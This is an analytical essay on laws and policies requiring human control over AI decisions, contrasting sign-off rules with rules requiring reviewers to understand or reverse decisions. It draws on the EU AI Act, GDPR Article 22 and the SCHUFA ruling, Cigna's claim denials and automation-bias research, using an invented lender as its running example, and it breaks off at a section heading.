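# Procedural and outcome-based rules for human control over AI decisions

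## What a rule on human control can require

Rules on human control over AI decisions are laws, regulations and company policies that give a person some part in the decisions an AI system makes or recommends. They apply to matters such as loans, job applications and parole, where a mistake can seriously harm someone. Some rules require a person to take a step, such as signing, reviewing or approving the decision. Others require the person to understand the decision, or to be able to explain or reverse it. The difference matters because a person can sign a decision without understanding it.

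Politicians often call for human control without defining it. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. Only one comes close to defining control. It requires that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The announcement does not specify who these people are, or how anyone would check that they can step in. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, but the principle covers all AI systems,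 including those that decide loan applications.

Four days later King Charles and a group of technology companies, among them Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, presented the Dumfries House Principles. These call for humans to keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences, as The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Responsibility may be less than control, since a person can be held responsible for a decision they had no power to change. The vagueness is deliberate. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosted the discussions, explained in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Researchers find the same gap in more technical discussions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI*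 that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard, while what it should entail is "typically unspecified".

A rule on human control can require very different things, as an invented case shows. A lender's AI system recommends 1,000 loan refusals a week, and 50 of them are wrong because the system misjudged applicants who meet the lender's own criteria. Nobody at the lender knows which 50 are wrong. A member of staff must approve each refusal before it goes out. The lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions. The member of staff is the *reviewer*, the person who must take the step or have the ability that the rule requires.

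Suppose the law now says that a human must control every refusal. That might mean only that the reviewer must sign all 1,000. It might mean that the reviewer can spot and stop a wrong refusal, which takes access to the file, some training, permission to say no, and time. One person working forty hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each case. Or it might mean that somebody has tested the reviewer and found that wrong refusals do get stopped. Under the first reading, the lender complies even if the reviewer approves the whole week's list unread and 50 people who qualified for a loan are refused.

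### Steps, abilities and results

A *procedural rule* requires a specified human step, such as a signature, a review or a second approval. The deployer complies if that step takes place, regardless of what the reviewer was thinking. An *outcome-based rule* requires that the reviewer demonstrably understands the decision, can explain it or can reverse it. "Outcome" here means a state or ability of the reviewer.

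A person who can understand, explain or reverse a decision cannot necessarily do all three. A reviewer with a cancel button can reverse a refusal without knowing why the system recommended it. Another may see that the system has misread an applicant's income but have no permission to change anything. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer who is to intervene needs both enough understanding to recognise that a case calls for action and enough control to act.

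Rules also differ in how much the deployer has to prove. A *capacity* standard is met if the reviewer could do what the rule requires, while a *demonstrated performance* standard requires someone to have shown, in a test or in the record of real cases, that the reviewer does it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is largely a capacity standard. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that assess creditworthiness. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that the article requires the power to overrule the system, and that a person's mere presence does not meet this requirement. It also says that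 a regulator is no better placed than a client to verify this ability. That seems a little too strong, since a regulator can usually demand records and order tests where a client cannot. Even so, the ability is hard to verify if nobody has exercised it, because there is very little to inspect.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up Sterz and colleagues' account of what the capacity for oversight consists of. On this account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access (roughly, the knowledge they need about it), self-control and fitting intentions. A deployer can provide for causal power and epistemic access in advance, through permissions, interfaces and training. Intentions are different because a reviewer may have every tool and certificate but simply want to get through the queue, and a description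 of the role would not reveal this.

That is the main reason to want evidence of performance as well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to build, defend and test software, pairs each condition for good review with an indicator that it holds. One condition is that the reviewer has more time than a competent person needs, and its indicator compares the median review time with the time available. The indicator for vigilance is how many deliberately planted faults the reviewer finds. The paper's minimum test is that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, whatever the process document states. By that test, the lender's signatures would not count as review if a month went by without a rejection. Rejections do not prove that the review is good, however, because a reviewer can reject cases for bad reasons. *Just AI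 Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone checking human supervision combine correction rates with a qualitative look at the cases.

None of these rules concerns whether the decision itself is accurate or fair. If the lender buys a better system that makes 5 wrong refusals a week instead of 50, applicants are better off, but a reviewer who signs everything still has no control. A law that capped the share of wrong refusals, or required equal error rates for men and women, would be a rule about the decisions, and the lender might meet it with no reviewer at all. Conversely, a reviewer might understand a refusal, explain it clearly, have full power to reverse it, and still wrongly let it stand.

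The separation is not complete. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which depends partly on the quality of decisions. Testing whether a reviewer catches wrong refusals also requires a view of which refusals are wrong. But such a test measures the difference the reviewer makes. If the system recommends 50 wrong refusals and all 50 are issued, the reviewer has made no difference, however good or bad the system is.

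### The gate and the switch

A rule can also specify the reviewer's position in the process, which people in the field usually describe as "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) think this spatial metaphor obscures more than it reveals and replace it with a causal distinction. At a *gate*, no decision takes effect until the human acts. At a *switch*, decisions take effect by default, and the human can intervene to stop or change them.

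Baum and Laux's best illustration comes from an older scale of levels of automation, on which each level gives the machine a little more authority. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and carries it out if the human does not. Baum and Laux argue that this single step on the scale changes the human's causal role in kind, from a gate (the approval requirement) to a switch (the veto window).

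A veto window, however long, is not equivalent to an approval requirement, because silence counts as consent. For example, a lender's reviewer might be off sick for a week with nobody to cover. If each loan refusal needs approval, 1,000 refusals are held until someone reviews them. If the reviewer instead has a day to veto each one, nearly all of them go out, including the wrong ones. Extending the window to three days would give the reviewer more opportunity to object, and in that sense more control, but refusals could still go out without anyone approving them.

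When a reviewer blocks a refusal, that act makes the difference at both a gate and a switch. The two differ in the cases the reviewer lets through. At a gate, even a routine sign-off is a necessary cause of the decision. At a switch, a reviewer who watches and lets a refusal pass has not caused it, though Baum and Laux do not consider the watching pointless, since the reviewer would have stopped a defective refusal.

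Timing matters especially for switches. If the lender holds refusals until a reviewer has had a chance to look through the batch on Friday, the reviewer can still stop any of them. If the reviewer audits the letters a month after they went out, the audit can change how the system behaves in future but not the letters already sent. People can also set limits before a system runs. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car combines these arrangements. It asks its driver to confirm each lane change (a gate), chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so a person can only adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. A rule that "the driver must have control" therefore needs to specify which decision it covers.

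Neither a gate nor a switch guarantees the quality of human control. A gate becomes a rubber stamp when the reviewer clicks "approve" on everything. A switch gives no real control when the veto window closes before anyone could read the file, or when the overseer is blamed for harm they cannot prevent, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control. Either can also work well. A judge exercises real control at a gate by weighing a risk score against the facts of the case and their own legal reasoning before deciding on parole, as does a safety operator with a switch who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and steps in based on an independent assessment.

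Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate, and this looks correct. They also define human oversight as a switch role, because they consider someone who must act for the process to run to be a component of it. This is harder to accept, since a reviewer who reads every file and sends back the mistaken refusals is overseeing the system in any ordinary sense of the word. But they accept that one person may hold both roles, which removes most of the disagreement, and what remains is largely about terminology.

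### Design, performance and management standards

Regulators of food, buildings and machinery faced a version of this problem long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene. A *design standard*, which the paper calls technology-based, applies at the stage of action and prescribes the equipment or the steps. A *performance standard* applies to the output and leaves the method to the firm. A *management-based rule* applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to analyse its own risks and draw up procedures for dealing with them.

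The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* gives installing a particular type of valve as an example of a prescribed means, and being able to evacuate everyone from a building in a set time as an example of a prescribed end. Food safety is the standard example for management-based rules. Inspectors in American meat plants used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, set limits at the critical points, monitor them, correct any breach and keep records.

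A procedural rule on human control closely resembles the design standard, and an outcome-based rule closely resembles the performance standard. The evacuation example is an especially good parallel for the outcome-based rule because both set a result at one point in a longer chain of causes. A building that people can leave in three minutes may still catch fire, and a reviewer who can reverse a refusal may still work with a bad system. A management-based rule for the lender would require a plan for training reviewers, checking their work and acting on failures. It is closer to a procedural rule, since the lender could carry out the whole plan without any reviewer understanding a single refusal.

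In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash (2003) distinguish loose performance standards from tight ones. A loose standard might require a railway to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. A requirement of "effective" oversight is loose, so somebody has to judge whether a deployer has met it. Coglianese and Nash also distinguish standards assessed by prediction, such as with a computer simulation of a nuclear plant, from those assessed by measurement, such as with a monitor in a smokestack. Requiring the capacity for control is similar to the first kind, and requiring demonstrated performance is similar to the second.

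Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule should depend on what the regulator can find out. Performance standards suit cases where the output is easy to measure. Design standards suit industries in which firms operate similarly and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, the case for management-based rules is strongest, provided that the regulator can get firms to take their own plans seriously. Deployers of AI vary widely and a reviewer's understanding is hard to observe, so by these criteria management-based rules seem to suit human control best. That would change if there were an easy and reliable way to measure what reviewers can do. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises decision makers to look closely at how they will enforce each alternative, which is quite relevant to human control.

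A lawmaker choosing a rule for the lender would need to know which requirement is hardest to fake, since a reviewer can sign without reading and can also recite a stock explanation without understanding it. The lawmaker would also need to know what an inspector could measure, because signatures are easier to count than comprehension is to assess. Finally, the lawmaker would need to know which rule leaves the reviewer with real authority, meaning effective control over whether a refusal goes out, and not just formal authority, the recognised right to decide. The lender's reviewer may have formal authority to reject all 1,000 refusals, but it is much less certain that someone with a queue, a target and a manager could reject even the 50 wrong ones.

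## Rules that require a human step, and how the step becomes a formality

A law can require several kinds of human step, alone or together. Each leaves something useful behind even when people do it badly, as the lender's loan refusals illustrate.

| Required step | What the lender must do | What remains if staff do it carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Have a named employee approve each refusal | A person whom a court can question, and a point at which someone could have said no |
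| Case review | Have the reviewer open the applicant's file first | A log of which files the reviewer opened, and for how long |
| Second reviewer | Have another employee approve the refusal too | Two named people and a second chance to refuse |
| Waiting period | Hold each refusal for a fixed number of days | Time for the applicant or a colleague to object |
| Written record | Have the reviewer write down the reasons | A document to compare with the facts later |

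A waiting period requires no effort from the lender's staff, but it helps only if somebody uses the time. A second reviewer can add less than it appears to, because each reviewer may assume the other has read the file.

The main argument for such rules is that they are easy to enforce. The lender knows what it must do, and an inspector can search a database for missing signatures in an afternoon without having to judge what a reviewer was thinking. A missing signature is a breach regardless of how well the lender's staff understand credit. A rule that requires reviewers to understand a decision invites disputes about what counts as understanding, and a rich deployer can prolong those disputes for years. A regulator with few staff and thousands of deployers to watch may protect more people by enforcing a modest rule than by adopting an ambitious one it can't enforce.

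The American foreclosure scandal of 2010 supports part of this case, although it didn't involve AI. In many states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must file a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the debt. Homeowners' lawyers discovered that employees of large mortgage companies were signing these statements in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute if he did nothing else in a full-time job. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

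The required step did little for homeowners while the signing went on. But it later gave their lawyers a named person to question and a false statement to point to, which an unsigned batch process would not have done. The rule also required the signer to swear to personal knowledge. If it had required only a signature, the 10,000 that Stephan signed each month would have complied.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

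Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, the rules for a decision depend on whether it includes a human step. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

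Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender can argue that it does not apply if an employee clicks to confirm each refusal. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that on a literal reading any nominal human involvement is enough, which gives deployers a reason to add a superficial reviewer. European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in 2018 guidance, which requires the involvement to be more than a token gesture. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without giving further detail.

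The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with another way around Article 22 in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman the court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

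If that was right, no part of the process was both automated and a decision. The court disagreed and found that all three conditions in Article 22 were met. First, the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. Second, SCHUFA produced that probability automatically. Third, it affected OQ significantly, because banks drew "strongly" on such scores. According to the German court that referred the case, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Where a score plays this determining role, calculating it is itself an automated decision, which is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

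The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions, including the duty to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank might be subject to that duty but could not fulfil it, since it generally does not have the information.

The court asked how far the stage before the human step determined the outcome, not whether anyone at the bank had thought about OQ's application. This test makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a clerk at the end of the process, and a court can apply it without judging what the clerk was thinking.

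The ruling has limits. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, questions whether a score is really a decision and notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. In another case, the parties could dispute that description. Agreement between human and machine is also difficult to use as evidence. At the invented lender, a perfect reviewer would confirm the 950 correct refusals out of 1,000, so the recommendation would lead to a refusal 95% of the time, which is arguably "almost all cases". A reviewer who never opens a file would confirm 100%. The agreement rate barely distinguishes the two reviewers, so a court would need other evidence to determine whether the lender's reviewer makes any difference.

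### The time a review takes

The simplest reason a human step becomes a formality is that there are too many cases. At the lender, one full-time reviewer handling the week's 1,000 refusals has only 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, enough to open the file, check the applicant's income and compare it with the lender's criteria, the refusals need 200 hours, or five full-time reviewers. Requiring a second reviewer to check each refusal to the same standard doubles that to ten.

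If the lender employs only one reviewer, that person can spend 12 minutes on each file and finish 200 a week. Because no refusal goes out without a sign-off, the other 800 applicants wait, and after a month more than 3,000 refusals are in the queue. Alternatively, the reviewer can read 200 files chosen at random and sign the other 800 unread. On average only 10 of the 50 wrong refusals will be among those read, so even a reviewer who catches every mistake in those files will approve about 40 wrong refusals. A law that requires review of every refusal but sets no minimum time or staffing lets the lender choose the second course and record 1,000 reviews.

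The design of the task can make the problem worse by making it quicker to agree with the system than to disagree. Suppose approving a refusal takes one click, while overturning it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's consent, which take ten minutes in all. Overturning the 50 wrong refusals would take more than eight hours and leave under two minutes for each file. The paperwork does discourage reviewers from overturning refusals carelessly, and Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures worth testing. But it would be fairer to the applicant if approving a refusal took as much work as overturning one.

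Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, which made them less engaged and more inclined to accept wrong suggestions. Labelling data is very different from deciding on a loan, but the incentive to avoid extra work by accepting the suggestion is much the same.

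Reviewers who are short of time neglect some files more than others. In 2026 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published findings from about 30 employers that use automated tools to recruit staff. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the tools only supported human decisions, because they required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. But the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all.

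One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the red candidates, unlike the green ones, do not get a human decision, even though the manager clicks the button for both.

This is close to the worst way to divide a reviewer's attention, because a candidate whom the tool has wrongly rejected will be among the reds, where the manager hardly looks. The findings do not show how many of the rejected candidates deserved to go further, so they are evidence about the review, not the tools' accuracy. They suggest that employers can sincerely believe they have human control when they do not. Some employers have dropped the human step. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel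 staff in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

### Cigna's denials

When reviewers are short of time, pay and targets can make cursory review routine. The best-documented case is at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's condition is not on the list, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who signs the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former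 Cigna doctor said that handling 50 at a time took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take one working week at that rate. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken the doctors 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 people working full time for two months. Even four minutes is a short time for a review. It was the time listed for a different task, deciding in advance whether to cover an expensive treatment, and medical directors complained that they could not do that well so quickly, according to a later article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group.

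ProPublica also described the incentives. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who did appeal, had to take his case to an outside reviewer before Cigna paid for a $350 blood test.

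Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that their work was biased and incomplete, and that it had built PxDx to speed up payment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a class action against the company, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx does seem to be a matching list rather than a trained model, but that makes little difference to the doctors' role.

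No court has yet decided what the doctors did. In March 2025, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. It let some of them proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, meaning its legal duty to run the plans in their interests. The patients alleged that under Cigna's policies "a Medical Director" determines whether a treatment is medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors were the ones using PxDx. The judge held that this reading, which would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", contradicts the plan's wording.

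At this stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling concerns what the words mean. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to certify a class. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

The plan, as the patients describe it, required a medical director to *determine* medical necessity, and a person who presses a button without considering the claim has arguably determined nothing. The same argument would have been much weaker if the plan had promised only a medical director's signature. A procedural rule can therefore be somewhat harder to abuse if it names an act that requires thought. But somebody then has to find out whether the thinking took place, which in this case has already involved almost 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna.

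### Automation bias

A reviewer with plenty of time may still defer to the system. Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The lender's reviewer mainly risks a commission error, by accepting a recommended refusal when the file shows that the applicant qualifies.

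Qazi, Ali and colleagues measured commission errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unaltered. For the other, the researchers inserted mistakes into the advice on three cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. Those with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients, but it suggests that training may not solve the problem. This agrees with older research reviewed by Green, in which automation bias persisted after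 training and after explicit instructions to check the system.

People can come to defer to a system more as they use it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) summarises experiments on different forms of AI assistance. Tools that gave people direct answers led to more reliance over time than tools that helped them deliberate. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola adds that deferring can be a rational response to tight deadlines and productivity targets at work.

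At the lender, 95% of the recommended refusals are correct, so a reviewer who approves every one is right 19 times out of 20. If the errors fall at random, the chance that the next 20 files contain no mistakes is better than one in three. On an ordinary day the reviewer sees no evidence that careful reading is worthwhile, and most of the applicants who could provide it never find out that the system misjudged them. The reviewer has even less reason to check the system as it becomes more accurate.

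Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than the human, but it outperformed both on tasks where the human was better. This undermines the assumption that adding a person to a strong system must make its decisions better. It does not prove that the human had no control, since a reviewer who rejects good advice is exercising control even though accuracy falls.

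### Who takes the blame

A signature also affects who answers for a mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish named the problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

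Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies that produced the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such an unreliable system into use.

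Blame of this kind can make the step a formality in two ways. The deployer can hold the reviewer responsible whether or not the review was any good, so it has less reason to pay for a good one. The reviewer may also find it safer to agree with the machine. If the lender's reviewer overrides a recommended refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender records a loss under the reviewer's name, but if the reviewer approves a wrong refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and no loss is recorded. A conscientious reviewer might still reject wrong refusals, but the lender has made that the greater personal risk. Holding signers responsible makes more sense when they also have enough time to read what they sign and can refuse to sign without penalty.

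### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green turns problems like these into a general argument against relying on human oversight of government algorithms. It draws on 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts, and runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a human oversees each decision.
2. The condition protects people only if the human can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
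3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt, and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose them to the staff who operate them.
5. Such policies therefore leave the harm in place and make it harder to hold anyone senior to account.

The first premise comes from the survey. Twenty of the 41 texts restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the decision. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which they describe as having the power to disagree, understanding the system and considering all the relevant information, but none of them defines it precisely. The second premise is hard to dispute if the policy is meant to prevent mistakes.

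Green's argument depends mostly on the third premise. For the texts that call for discretion, Green cites studies in which people misjudged when to trust an algorithm and usually made things worse when they departed from it. For those that call for understanding, experiments found that explanations often increased trust in wrong advice. Green acknowledges contrary evidence from a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

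For the fourth premise, Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court was reassured that judges kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because if the score cannot change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

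Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than letting algorithms run alone. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned, and the more individual judgement a decision required, the less place an algorithm would have in it. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to produce evidence that they could do the job, ideally from experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. One of Green's models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

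The argument is strong, but the third premise combines two different failures. Some reviewers defer to the machine. Others override it and, in Green's view, decide badly, such as American judges who often reject recommendations to release defendants before trial. Both failures are a problem for anyone who wants accurate and fair decisions, but only deference is a failure of human control, since the judges are plainly in control. The evidence for the third premise is therefore a weaker case against human control than against expecting human control to improve decisions.

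The fourth premise depends on what would happen without the policy. If the lender would have used the system anyway, a reviewer who stops only 10 of the 50 wrong refusals still leaves those 10 applicants better off. If the law or public opposition would otherwise have kept the system out, the weak reviewer has helped the lender adopt it, and the 40 people a week whose wrong refusals the reviewer misses are worse off. The second possibility is quite realistic for governments, which Green is writing about, but it seems less so for private lenders, many of whom would automate regardless.

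Better-designed reviews might also weaken the third premise. Green leaves open how much reviews can be improved and mentions one promising method, having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But Green argues that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended, and that by catching its errors they would make it harder to oppose. That argument is sound against some systems, such as those that expand surveillance, but it has little force against the lender's, where the only complaint is that 50 qualified people a week do not get their loans.

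Some of Green's objections also apply to institutional oversight. A written justification, a public hearing and a council vote are all procedural steps, and an agency could commission a long report that no councillor reads. But an agency cannot meet the requirement for evidence that reviewers can do their job just by completing a form, at least if someone independent runs the test. That requirement would also be the easiest part of the proposal to apply to a private company, which has no electorate to consult but does have reviewers to test.

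## Requiring that a human understands the decision

A law could require reviewers to understand each decision before approving it, instead of requiring only their signature. This requirement is vague unless the law specifies whether they must understand the system's limits, the particular output, the facts of the case or the consequences of acting on the output. The list of abilities in the EU's AI Act combines several of these.

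Suppose one of the lender's 50 wrong refusals went to a nurse who works for two hospitals. The nurse's combined income is well above the lender's minimum of £30,000, but the system counted only one salary. A reviewer could understand any one of the four things without understanding the other three.

| What the reviewer understands | What the reviewer knows | What the reviewer may not know |
|---|---|---|
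| The system's limits | The system often misses a second salary | That this applicant has one |
| This output | The system recommended refusal because it recorded an income of £24,000 | That the figure is wrong |
| The facts of the case | The nurse earns £41,000 from two jobs | Why the system recommended refusal |
| The consequences of acting | A refusal will cost the nurse a flat | Whether the nurse qualifies for the loan |

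Only the facts of the case and the lender's criteria are enough to show that this refusal is wrong. The other kinds of understanding mainly help a reviewer who is short of time. With 2.4 minutes per file, a reviewer who knows that the system misses second salaries can start with applicants who have two employers. Knowing which income the system recorded lets the reviewer confirm the mistake quickly, and knowing the consequences helps them decide which files deserve more time.

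The workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* illustrate the value of knowing a system's limits. Computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were more positive about using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded.

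The same person doesn't need to have all four kinds of understanding. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct the report on one patient, while a system designer checks whether performance is declining across many. At the lender, an analyst who sees all 1,000 refusals is more likely than the reviewer to discover that the system misses second salaries. A rule could assign that task to the analyst, as long as it also made sure that the reviewer heard about the problem.

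### Testing what a reviewer understands

Researchers have two main ways to test whether someone understands how an AI system behaves. In *forward prediction*, the person sees a new case and predicts the system's output. The lender could show its reviewer 20 new applications and ask which ones the system will recommend refusing. In *counterfactual prediction*, the person says what change in the input would alter the output, such as how much more the nurse would have to earn for the system to recommend approval. The lender can check either answer by running the application through the system, so nobody has to judge whether the recommendation is right. But the lender has to allow for guessing, because a reviewer who always predicts approval will score 70% if the system recommends approval for 70% of applications.

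The two tests can give different results. Suppose most low earners in the lender's area live in one district, and the reviewer believes the system penalises that district when it actually penalises low income. The reviewer will predict many outputs correctly, but will wrongly expect the recommendation to change if an applicant moved to another district on the same salary.

An experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people's ability to predict an AI's decisions can differ from their understanding of its rule. The researchers asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. On each graph, a coloured overlay marked the part that the AI had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 graphs, with the right answer shown each time, and then predicted another 20 without feedback. The researchers varied the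 overlay's accuracy. With a fully accurate overlay, participants predicted 69% of the classifications correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When only 70% of the overlay matched the part that mattered, they scored 54%.

The averages obscure large differences between participants. Of the 51 people with a fully accurate overlay, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Everyone was also asked what pattern the AI used, and only 12 of the 23 good predictors named it. Nine described a wrong pattern and two gave none. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Even so, a good score on forward prediction is weak evidence that a reviewer knows why the system does what it does, so a regulator who cares about this should test counterfactual prediction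 too.

### Why self-report is weak evidence

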